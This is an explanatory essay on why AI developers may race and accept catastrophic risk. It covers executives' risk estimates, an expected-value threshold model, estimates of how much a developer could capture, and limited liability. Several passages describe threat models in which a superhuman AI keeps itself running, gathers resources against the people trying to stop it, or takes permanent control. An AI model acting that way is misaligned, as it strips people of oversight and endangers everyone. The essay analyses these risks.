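# Unbounded payoffs from superhuman AI and developers' incentives to race and accept catastrophic risk

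## The gamble a developer faces

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The first to succeed might earn more than any business in history. Some of their leaders have said publicly that the technology has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, yet they continue to build it. This may be partly because a developer would gain an enormous amount if it won but would bear only a small fraction of the damage if it caused a catastrophe, and its rivals are making the same calculation.

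### What the heads of AI companies have said

At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him in July 2026 whether he still believed this, he neither repeated the range nor withdrew it. He said the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided "to look on the bright side", according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The magazine's write-up, which ran in the Hindustan Times as *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, remarks that this outlook suits his interests. Senator Ted Cruz has since claimed that Musk told him the chance was 10 to 20 percent, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I.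 Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has given a slightly higher estimate. In August 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) cited his figure of a 25 percent chance that the future goes "really, really badly". He had earlier put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". By September 2026 he had stopped offering a single number.

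The newest figures come from Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, that Christiano gave a lecture in which he saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI systems acting against their makers' intentions would stop ordinary life for his listeners, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. He thought the odds of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

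These numbers are guesses, and some of the people involved say so. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, once answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when an interviewer asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. The figures also should not be averaged, because the speakers are not all describing the same event. An AI that "goes bad" might do far less than kill everyone, and Christiano's 20 percent includes people caught up in the damage.

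These risks are still very large by the standards of other engineering fields. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them with the risk of a bridge failing. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10 percent risk is ten thousand times that, and in the case of AI everyone is exposed to it.

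The companies say something similar, without percentages, in documents where the law requires them to be careful. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks to investors. In it, the company acknowledged that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors expected the company to be worth more than 1 trillion dollars.

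### Superhuman systems and catastrophe

A superhuman system is an AI that clearly outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, programming, planning, negotiation and persuasion. Many writers call this "superintelligence". Others call it AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, though they often mean a system that only matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the Economist interview, Musk guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.

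"Catastrophe" here means an outcome that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. Mass unemployment or a ruinous cyberattack would be terrible, but neither counts because people could recover from them.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives the main reason for worry, which is that it is possible to build a machine far better than people at the things that matter for taking power, and that it may pursue goals that don't fit human welfare unless its makers give it ones that do. Almost any goal would give such a machine reason to keep itself running and gather resources, which could set it against the people who might want to stop it. Häggström thinks it is much more debatable when such a machine could be built than whether it could be.

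### The developer's bet

Expected value is the standard tool for weighing a gamble. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose you can pay 1 dollar to roll a die. If you roll one to five, you collect 3 dollars, and if you roll a six, you pay another 6. The expected value is (5/6 × 3) − (1/6 × 6) − 1, or 50 cents in your favour. This is an average per roll, so after 600 rolls you would probably be about 300 dollars ahead. If a six costs 12 dollars instead of 6, the expected value drops to minus 50 cents and the game is no longer worth playing.

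A developer's choice has the same shape. Let p be the probability of catastrophe. With probability 1 − p the system works safely and the developer gains the prize, V. With probability p there is a catastrophe and the developer suffers a private loss, L, on top of missing the prize. Either way it has spent an investment, I. Going ahead has positive expected value if

(1 − p)V − pL − I > 0

In the dice game, V was 3, L was 6, I was 1 and p was one in six. Unlike the player in that game, the developer cannot repeat the gamble 600 times.

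V includes only the developer's own gains. If its system cures a disease, V includes the profit on the treatment but not the patient's extra years of life. Likewise, L includes only the developer's own losses, such as its existing business and the value its owners and managers put on their own lives, and not the harm the catastrophe does to everyone else.

Anthropic's filing gives a sense of how large I can be. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists an agreement to spend at least 110 billion dollars with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and others to spend up to 120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI over terms running into 2029. Not all of this spending is a bet on superhuman AI, since the same computers serve today's customers. A firm deciding whether to enter should count I in full. Once the money is spent and can't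 be recovered, I drops out and the firm only needs (1 − p)V − pL to be above zero, which is an easier test. So a developer could have been wrong to start and still find, by its own estimates, that it should continue.

In a hypothetical case where V is $1,000 billion, L is $100 billion and I is $200 billion, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe makes the bet worth 900 − 10 − 200, or $690 billion. At a 25 percent risk, catastrophe is two and a half times as likely, but the bet's value to the firm falls by only about a quarter, to 750 − 25 − 200, or $525 billion.

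The inequality is a simplification, most of all in treating p as fixed, like the chance of a die showing six. Amodei objected to this picture in his September 2026 interview with CNN, which the Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes at length. He said that speaking of a 10 percent chance makes it sound like "a roll of the dice", when the future really forks: on the right path the chance of things going wrong is very low, and on the wrong path it could be higher than 10 percent. His point is fair, and if anything it makes the developer's position harder to excuse, because p then depends partly on what developers do, including how much money and staff they put into speed instead of safety.

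The probability p has to account for the risk from every release leading up to the payoff. Häggström warns against judging each new model separately. Suppose a developer accepts a 2 percent risk for one release, then for the next, and its competitors do the same. After 35 such releases, the chance that at least one has ended in catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or slightly more than half.

### Whose gain and whose loss

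Häggström opens his paper with a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, and a drawbridge ahead has begun to rise. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. The heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they are risking, whereas the driver, as Häggström observes, at least asked his passengers.

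Economists distinguish between a decision's private payoff, which is what it is worth to whoever makes it, and its social payoff, which is what it is worth to everyone combined. If a factory saves $1 million by pouring dye into a river, and this costs the fishermen downstream $3 million, the private payoff is $1 million and the social payoff is minus $2 million. The fishermen's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

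Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have built an economic model of firms competing to develop AGI. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes one of its premises, that a catastrophe would affect everyone, whichever firm caused it. When one developer speeds up and so adds to the danger, the hazard externality is the part of the added danger that falls on other people. Häggström's arithmetic gives an idea of its size. If a new model had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,000. He does not think this calculation settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to well-known puzzles. The developer's inequality does not include these expected deaths unless a law or the developer's scruples add them to L.

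The inequality also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it judges a bet by expected value alone. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and a coin flip for 100. Most people are not risk-neutral when the stakes are high, and would refuse to bet their house on a coin flip even if winning paid slightly more than the house is worth. Musk may be unusual here. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him, and he answered yes, though people can choose not to board a rocket.

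He said he was taking part in AI because he could not stop it. "So you can either be a spectator or a participant", he said in June 2025, and he preferred to participate. Decisions based on what other people will do can lead to what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. When the front rows at a concert stand up, the rows behind have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing and sees no better than before, but anyone who sits down sees nothing. Firms can be stuck in the same way in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Each might prefer a slower and safer race but loses out if it slows down alone. They may even keep racing when the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative.

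### The argument in three steps

Put together, these pieces give an argument that developers will accept far too much risk.

1. The prize is practically unlimited. A superhuman system could do almost any work that people now pay one another to do, and the developer that owned it could collect much of the proceeds, so V has no ordinary ceiling.
2. The firm's own loss is limited. It can lose its money, its business and its future, but L contains almost nothing of what happens to everyone else.
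3. So almost any risk passes the firm's test. Hold L and I fixed and let V grow. For any p short of certainty, (1 − p)V sooner or later outweighs pL + I.

Critics dispute every step of this argument. A superhuman system might create vast wealth without its developer keeping much of it. Ibrahim doubts that anyone can foresee the age of abundance Musk predicts. The loss might not be limited either, because the founders and shareholders would presumably die with everyone else, and they might think no profit could make up for that.

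Even if the argument's calculation is right, it may not be what motivates developers. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that the race gets riskier as more firms join it, which is a separate cause from the size of the prize. *If Anyone Builds It* grants the game-theoretic account "a grain of truth" but argues that it is overdone. The book gives more weight to people's optimism about their favored solutions, their having long been used to frightening odds, and the likelihood that some people who quote a probability of doom have never quite believed it.

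## How large the prize could be and how much of it a developer could keep

The argument that developers will accept too much risk starts from the idea that the prize is unbounded, which can mean several things. In some economists' models, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which would make the prize infinite too. The prize could also be finite but far larger than any sum businesses deal in. Or it could be unbounded only legally, because no law or contract limits what the winner may keep. The same is true of a corner shop's profits, so the lack of a legal limit isn't worrying by itself. OpenAI did limit its first outside investors' returns to 100 times their investment, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

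The argument works even if V is finite, as long as it is enormous. Suppose V were $3 trillion for the earlier hypothetical firm, with its private loss of $100 billion and investment of $200 billion. Going ahead would have a positive expected value of $10 billion (300 − 90 − 200) even at a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on how many trillions a developer could realistically expect, which in turn depends on how much society would gain and how much of that gain the developer could keep.

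### Russell's quadrillions

The best-known estimate of the gain to society comes from *If We Succeed* (2022) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell asks what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He sets this at the 88th percentile in the United States, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. He leaves aside science-fiction hopes such as endless life and faster-than-light travel.

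World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion a year. Economists convert a yearly gain into a single sum by calculating its present value, the amount of money today that would be equally good. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $20 in the bank pays $1 a year forever, so each yearly dollar is worth $20 now. The whole gain is therefore worth about $13.5 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion).

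The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 10 percent, the same gain would be worth half as much. The result also depends on how soon the gain arrives. Russell calculates a value of $9.4 quadrillion if the technology spreads over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed railways, electricity, aircraft and computers. Russell thinks general-purpose AI could produce the next one without revolutionary inventions, by applying existing knowledge more cheaply and on a larger scale. For example, software and robots could design and build a bridge for a village, which would not have to find engineers and contractors or the money for their wages.

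A year later, Russell told the US Senate that the figure was about $14 quadrillion, in testimony published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He called AI investment at the time "just a rounding error in comparison" and described the prize as a magnet that pulls harder the closer people get to it. By December 2025, the figure was $15 quadrillion in Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast on which he appeared.

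Russell's sum is an estimate of what success would be worth to humanity as a whole, and most of the gain would go to people who are now poor. A developer could not treat it as a forecast of its own earnings.

### Replacing paid work

Current wages give a more direct idea of what customters might pay a developer. World output is above $110 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of the world's income goes to people for their work, which comes to roughly $60 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, receiving that amount every year forever is worth $1.2 quadrillion today, or about $2 quadrillion if wages would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year.

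A superhuman system, as defined here, does intellectual work, so it could not lay bricks or lift patients without good robots. If intellectual work accounts for half of all wages, which is only a guess, the smaller figure drops to $600 trillion.

Not all of this money is a gain to society. Suppose a company replaces a bookkeeper it pays $50,000 a year with an AI that costs $20,000 a year. The company saves $30,000 and the developer takes in $20,000, but the bookkeeper loses $50,000. Society gains only the value of whatever she does next, plus the value of her free time, minus the cost of running the AI. A developer can therefore earn a great deal by automating work even when the gain to society is small.

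Whether people would find other paid work is disputed. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people to keep jobs only while they cost less than machines, and think machines would eventually become cheaper.

### Speeding up research

If AI systems could do research, they might also discover better ways to produce things and to build AI. *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical hundred million virtual Einsteins and notes that people could add more just by adding computers. Human researchers, by contrast, take decades to raise and train.

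Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what this could do to growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In a simplified version of their model, the stock of useful ideas, A, grows at a yearly rate of

growth rate of A = k × A^φ

where k is a constant and φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones once machines do the searching. If φ is zero, growth is steady and never reaches infinity. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, and growth slows down. If φ is positive, growth keeps accelerating.

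Suppose φ is 1 and ideas are growing by 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 25 years. Growth is then 4 percent a year, so the second doubling takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on. The intervals add up to 50 years, by which time A has doubled infinitely many times and output, which depends on A, has reached infinity at what mathematicians call a singularity.

Nobody has shown that φ would be positive. Evidence from human research suggests that new ideas have been getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the output of the average American researcher halves about every 13 years. Automated research would have to overcome that decline to produce an explosion.

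More recent work usually treats the singularity as a sign that something is wrong with the equations. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) allows for infinite consumption but shows that, if utility is bounded, even this would give each person only a finite benefit. Growiec and Prettner say that infinite output is physically impossible. They expect economic growth to rise towards the historical growth rate of computing power, 20 to 30 percent a year. Computers and robots can multiply faster than workers can, so once people are no longer essential to production, the economy can grow about as fast as its stock of machines.

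At those rates, the world economy would reach Russell's tenfold gain in about nine to thirteen years.

RAND, an American research institute, gives a much more modest estimate. Its analysts compared a world where AI only assists people with one where fully autonomous AI can replace them, and ran their model many times with randomly drawn assumptions. Autonomous AI added an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth. The median was 2.6, so some very favourable runs pulled the average up. The analysts call these results an upper bound because they assume that advanced AI is safe and works as intended. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, an extra 3.8 points would make the economy about three times as large after thirty years as it would have been without them.

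History gives some support to both views. According to figures from The Economist, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That’s Not So Bullish*, the world economy grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700, by 0.5 percent from then until 1820, and by 2.8 percent in the twentieth century. Growth has accelerated before, but a rise to 20 or 30 percent would be another jump, this time about tenfold, and it would have to happen within a few years or decades.

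### Power that rivals cannot challenge

A developer with a large enough lead might gain power over others, which money does not measure well. Growiec and Prettner expect that if several groups built superhuman AI at about the same time, small differences between the systems would grow as each improved itself, until one dominated the others. They think the pressure to hand decisions to AI may be strongest in war, where waiting for a person to approve each action slows an army down. A lead in AI could then become military superiority, and its holder could dictate terms to everyone else.

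This would make V almost impossible to calculate, because someone who controls a government can change the laws that limit profits. A firm is also least likely to collect this part of the prize. The state where the developer is based would have strong reason to take such a weapon for itself. In Growiec and Prettner's main scenario, the AI takes permanent control, and its developer would have the same standing as everyone else and may have none at all.

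In a 2019 interview with TechCrunch, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that the company might capture the light cone of all future value in the universe, and that it would not be right for one group of investors to have that. The light cone includes everything that a signal sent from Earth at the speed of light could ever reach, and therefore everything that anyone starting from Earth could ever affect.

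In the same interview, as Benzinga recounts, Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it might one day earn revenue, and that it would build an intelligent system and ask it how to repay investors. OpenAI announced that year that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to the people who financed it. The phrase "light cone" appears again in Efrati's *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the ‘Light Cone’*, which describes superintelligence as Altman's primary ambition.

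### What could hold the gain down

The most serious economic objection is that the slowest task in a production process limits the output of the whole process. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work of making a product instantly and for free, but people still have to do the other 10 percent. If everyone who used to work on the product moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most tenfold, however capable the AI becomes. With half the work automated, output can only double. Russell's tenfold gain would require machines to take over at least nine tenths of all work, if people could not buy other things in place of those that still needed human labor.

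A shortage of one input does little harm when another can easily replace it. Growiec and Prettner show that adding machines can keep an economy growing indefinitely if machines substitute well enough for people, but not if production still requires people alongside them. People can accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether machines will do the whole job in courts, in hospitals and on building sites.

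A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in 1800, while a factory needs far fewer workers to make each shirt. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to shirts, and services like them take up a larger share of spending. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, suggests that the effect may explain why information technology has done less for the whole economy than earlier inventions, and that it may limit growth from AI too. The foundation concedes that the theory could be wrong, since AI might prove useful across far more of the economy than the internet did.

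Matter and energy set a harder limit. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, while sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 trillion watts. If energy use grew by 25 percent a year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the planet in about 41 years. Output might grow faster than energy use if machines became more efficient, but not forever. Growiec and Prettner list more immediate obstacles, including electricity grids, cooling and the limits to making chips smaller. They assume that investment will overcome these obstacles, so their 20 to 30 percent figure depends on power stations being built on time.

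Russell adds that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. An AI can design a better flat in central London but can't add land there, so if people spent their new wealth bidding for the same places, some of the gain would go to landlords.

None of these limits brings the gain close to the scale of ordinary business. A doubling of today's output would still be worth more than $2 quadrillion at a 5 percent discount rate. Delay could reduce V more, because private investors discount the future more steeply than Russell does. A dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth 38 cents now at 5 percent, but only 6 cents at 15 percent, which is closer to the return investors want from a risky venture.

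Forecasters have overestimated growth before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected technology to push economic growth well above its old trend. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no such break, with growth passing 3.5 percent only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. This is a good reason to be wary of confident dates, but it is weaker evidence about superhuman systems because none existed in those years.

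### The share that innovators keep

Developers of superhuman AI face the same problem as an alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold. The alchemist would be rich until other people learned the trick, or until there was so much gold that its price collapsed.

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the extra profits that American firms made by keeping some of the returns from their innovations, both for non-farm business as a whole and for major industries. He found that firms kept only a minuscule fraction of the gain to society.

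Nordhaus compared productivity with prices. When an invention lets a firm make something more cheaply, the firm can leave its price unchanged and keep the saving, or competition can force it to pass the saving on. In an earlier version of the study, covering 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the saving. He judged that imitation then reduced their extra profits by about 20 percent a year, which left them with about 2.2 percent over an innovation's whole life.

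This average covers a huge number of small improvements, many of which no patent could protect, and a few firms did far better. Still, it is the best starting point available, and the AI market so far looks more like the economy Nordhaus studied than like a monopoly.

The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of models about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Customers paid $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022, and could pay 7 cents by October 2024. A developer that relied on selling that level of ability would have lost nearly all its income per word in two years.

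Rivals also catch up. Some developers publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone with enough computers can run it. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A customer can therefore often wait a few months and then run a similar model for little more than the cost of the electricity and chips.

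The lead also changes quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 7 September 2026, with 53 points each on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led alone with 58.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman doubts that AI will be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it", and says he would bet against this even for consumer products. He compares AI with the transistor, which Bell Labs developed in 1947. Bell Labs' parent company licensed it widely, so other firms made much of the money that followed. Altman has a reason to sound modest, since a company that promised to own the whole market would attract competition regulators. But he had for years distinguished between the value OpenAI would create and the value it would keep.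 In Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, he hoped that OpenAI's work would enable $300 trillion of value for other companies and that OpenAI would capture some of it.

Suppliers take their cut too, as Amazon and SpaceXAI will under Anthropic's contracts for computing.

Finally, a government could take some of the prize. During the Second World War, the United States raised its tax on excess profits, meaning those above a level it treated as normal, to 95 percent. In 1946 Congress put nuclear technology under a government monopoly and barred private patents on atomic weapons. Superhuman AI could bring in unheard-of profits and decide wars, so it would give a government both reasons to step in. A firm about to earn most of the world's income could not expect to pay only ordinary corporate tax, as a firm worth $2 trillion can. So the share that a developer keeps probably falls as the prize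 grows.

### Whether a self-improving lead would change this

Nordhaus studied innovators who could not copy themselves and inventions that did not invent anything themselves. A superhuman system might copy itself and invent new things, in which case the patterns he found might not hold.

The model with the 50-year singularity shows why. If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months behind, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion under steady growth, but the gap widens under accelerating growth. Twelve months before the singularity, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as its rival. Three months before, it is twice as capable, and one month before, four times. Real growth would stop short of infinity, but a lead that matters little today could become decisive before growth stops.

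The leader might also stop selling its best system and instead use it privately to design drugs, trade shares or run its own companies. Imitators usually learn from a product they can buy, test and take apart, so rivals would have no model to study. Customers would also not benefit from a falling price.

This objection is a reasonable one to using 2.2 percent as a firm prediction, but it is a weaker reason to expect a share close to 100 percent. A self-improving system would still need chips, electricity and laboratories that other people own, and those owners could raise their prices once they saw what was happening. Employees could take ideas to rivals. A system that was secretly buying up the economy would also be an obvious target for the state. To keep nearly everything, a developer would have to be able to defy its own government, and it would then be seizing power more than earning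 a profit.

### Present revenues and a range for V

For now, developers sell at ordinary prices and spend far more than they could without outside money. In Sherwood News' *Altman we do weird things like building massive data centers*, Altman says OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because of a belief in universal prosperity.

That revenue is large, though small compared with the spending and the claims. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's had topped $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure comes from audited accounts, and both are recent sales extrapolated to a full year. Together they equal less than 0.25% of what the world pays for work.

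Investors are paying for much more than that. Bloomberg reported in September, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware. These are plans, and not all of the spending is for AI, but even the full sum is about 1/19,000 of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion. His "rounding error" is still accurate three years later, if his prize is the right comparison.

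V includes only what one developer keeps, so the table multiplies the gain to society by the share that all innovators keep, and then by one developer's part of that share.

| Case | Gain to society | Kept by all innovators | One developer's part | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output rises by a tenth, permanently | $220 trillion | 2.2% | one third | $1.6 trillion |
| Russell's gain, spread over twenty years | $6.8 quadrillion | 2.2% | one third | $50 trillion |
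| Russell's gain, all at once, with a self-improving lead | $13.5 quadrillion | 20% | all of it | $2.7 quadrillion |

The first row is a tenth of $110 trillion a year multiplied by 20, following Russell's method. The one-third shares and the 20 percent are assumptions. All three rows use his 5 percent interest rate. If an investor wanted a 15 percent return, every value of V would fall by at least two thirds.

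The lowest figure is close to investors' current valuations of the leading developers. Someone could justify those valuations by expecting AI to be a very useful product that raises output by a tenth, without believing in superhuman systems. The $50 trillion case assumes that AI transforms the world economy, but not that a developer keeps an unusually large share of the gain. Nearly 98 percent would still go to customers and competitors, and the developer would share the rest with its rivals.

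The bottom row is more than fifty times higher again. A bigger gain to society accounts for only a factor of two. The rest comes from assuming that one developer beats all the others and that nobody, including its own government, takes its winnings.

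## Why expected value stops restraining a single firm

Expected value discourages a gamble only if the gambler has enough to lose. Even on the lowest estimate of V above, a developer could gain more than a trillion dollars, while its own possible loss is much smaller. Rearranging the developer's inequality shows how much risk the developer could accept.

### The risk threshold

Going ahead has positive expected value if (1 − p)V − pL − I > 0. Collecting the terms that contain p on one side gives V − I > p(V + L), and dividing by V + L gives

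p < (V − I) / (V + L)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, p*. The developer expects to gain by going ahead if the risk is below p* and to lose if it is above.

Suppose the developer has already spent its investment, so I is zero, and its private loss, L, is $100 billion. The middle column of the table gives the threshold for three sizes of prize. The last column gives the threshold if the developer had to count a loss of $1 million for each of the world's 8 billion people, which would raise L to $8 quadrillion.

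| V | p* if L is $100 billion | p* if L is $8 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 0.0012% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 0.012% |
| $10 trillion | 99% | 0.12% |

In the middle column, the threshold approaches 100 percent as the prize grows. The gap between p* and 100 percent is (L + I)/(V + L), so once V is much larger than L, a prize ten times larger makes the gap about ten times smaller. A firm that still has to pay for its investment is a little more cautious. If I is $200 billion, the threshold is 73 percent for a prize of $1 trillion and 97 percent for $10 trillion.

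The last column is only an illustration. It values a life at a million dollars, less than a tenth of the figure American regulators use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It also leaves out what other people would gain from a superhuman system, so it can't be used to decide what risk society should accept. But it does show how much the developer's choice depends on L. With the same prize of $10 trillion, the developer would accept a 99 percent risk at the smaller L and refuse a risk of one in 500 at the larger one.

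Modest penalties barely change this. If a government added $100 billion to L, the threshold for a $10 trillion prize would fall from 99 to 98 percent. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would require an L of nine times V, or $90 trillion, which is more than four fifths of annual world output.

### What keeps the private loss small

The law treats a company as separate from its owners, so if it can't pay what it owes, the shareholders lose their shares but not their other property. Someone who puts $1,000 into a company that goes on to do $1 trillion of damage loses $1,000. This rule, called limited liability, is useful because few people would buy shares in a company they don't run if they could lose everything they own. But the victims bear any damage the company can't pay for.

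Lawyers call people or firms "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the precautions they take. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. A company can be in the same position, such as Shavell's example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

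The utility's first mistake may be to build the plant at all. Its second may be to spend too little on safety once the plant is running. Ideally, it would choose the precautions that minimize

cost of precautions + probability of accident × harm

but if it cares only about its own expected costs, it will minimize

cost of precautions + probability of accident × its assets

Suppose an accident would do $5 billion of harm, and a $1 million safety system would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The system prevents an expected $5 million of harm, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the utility only an expected $100,000, so the utility won't buy it.

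Shavell shows that if firms must pay for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets will take no precautions. They have more reason to take care under a negligence rule, where taking the care the law requires frees them from liability. Insurance is also less attractive to firms with few assets. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay themselves.

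A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for the damage from a very bad cyberattack, so it is not judgment proof against ordinary accidents. But a loss of $8 quadrillion would be 8,000 times its value. After a catastrophe in the sense used here, there might also be no court to order payment and nobody to receive it. The developer would lose its existing business, but fines it could face only after the catastrophe would add nothing to L.

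Pay can reduce employees' losses still further. Many technology firms give staff share options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a manager can buy shares at $100. A safe plan would make each share worth $110, while a risky plan would make it worth either $200 or nothing, with equal chances. Shareholders should prefer the safe plan, because $110 is more than the risky plan's average of $100. But an option is worth $10 under the safe plan and an average of $50 under the risky one, because the manager gains $100 if the risky plan works and loses nothing if it fails, since she doesn't have to buy the shares.

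Venture investors are in a similar position. A fund might back thirty companies and expect one great success to make up for most of the others failing, so it would rather each company pursue an enormous payoff than a safe, moderate profit. Founders who own billions of dollars' worth of shares have more to lose than a manager with options, but the value of those shares, which is part of L, stays fixed however large V becomes.

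*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. A start-up that grows more slowly than it promised can lose its investors within a year or two, whereas a huge claim for damages is rare and uncertain. Managers trying to keep their company alive may therefore worry far more about the next funding round than about such a claim.

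### Whether fear of death would stop them

The people who run a developer would presumably die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. The simplest way to account for this is to put a price on their lives. If ten executives each valued their life at $10 billion, this would add $100 billion to L. As with the penalty above, the threshold for a $10 trillion prize would fall only from 99 to 98 percent. Any fixed price becomes unimportant if V grows enough.

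But people don't value their lives like this when the risk is large. If workers accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying each year for another $1,000 of pay, economists say the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure only describes the trades people make when the danger is small. As Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, it doesn't mean many people would accept certain death for $10 million.

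Polborn measures the stakes in wellbeing instead of dollars. A catastrophe counts as −1, surviving without the prize as 0, and winning the prize as π. If the alternative is carrying on as before, a person takes a bet with probability p of catastrophe only if (1 − p)π is greater than p, which means p must be below π/(1 + π). Someone for whom π is 1 would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse those odds, however large the prize. In a numerical example, he sets π at 0.1, which gives a threshold of 9 percent.

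This is an example of bounded utility, where no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing above a certain level. A founder's second trillion dollars buys very little that the first trillion didn't. For someone like this, the threshold levels off below 100 percent as the prize grows, at a point that depends on how much better the best possible life would be than the one he already has.

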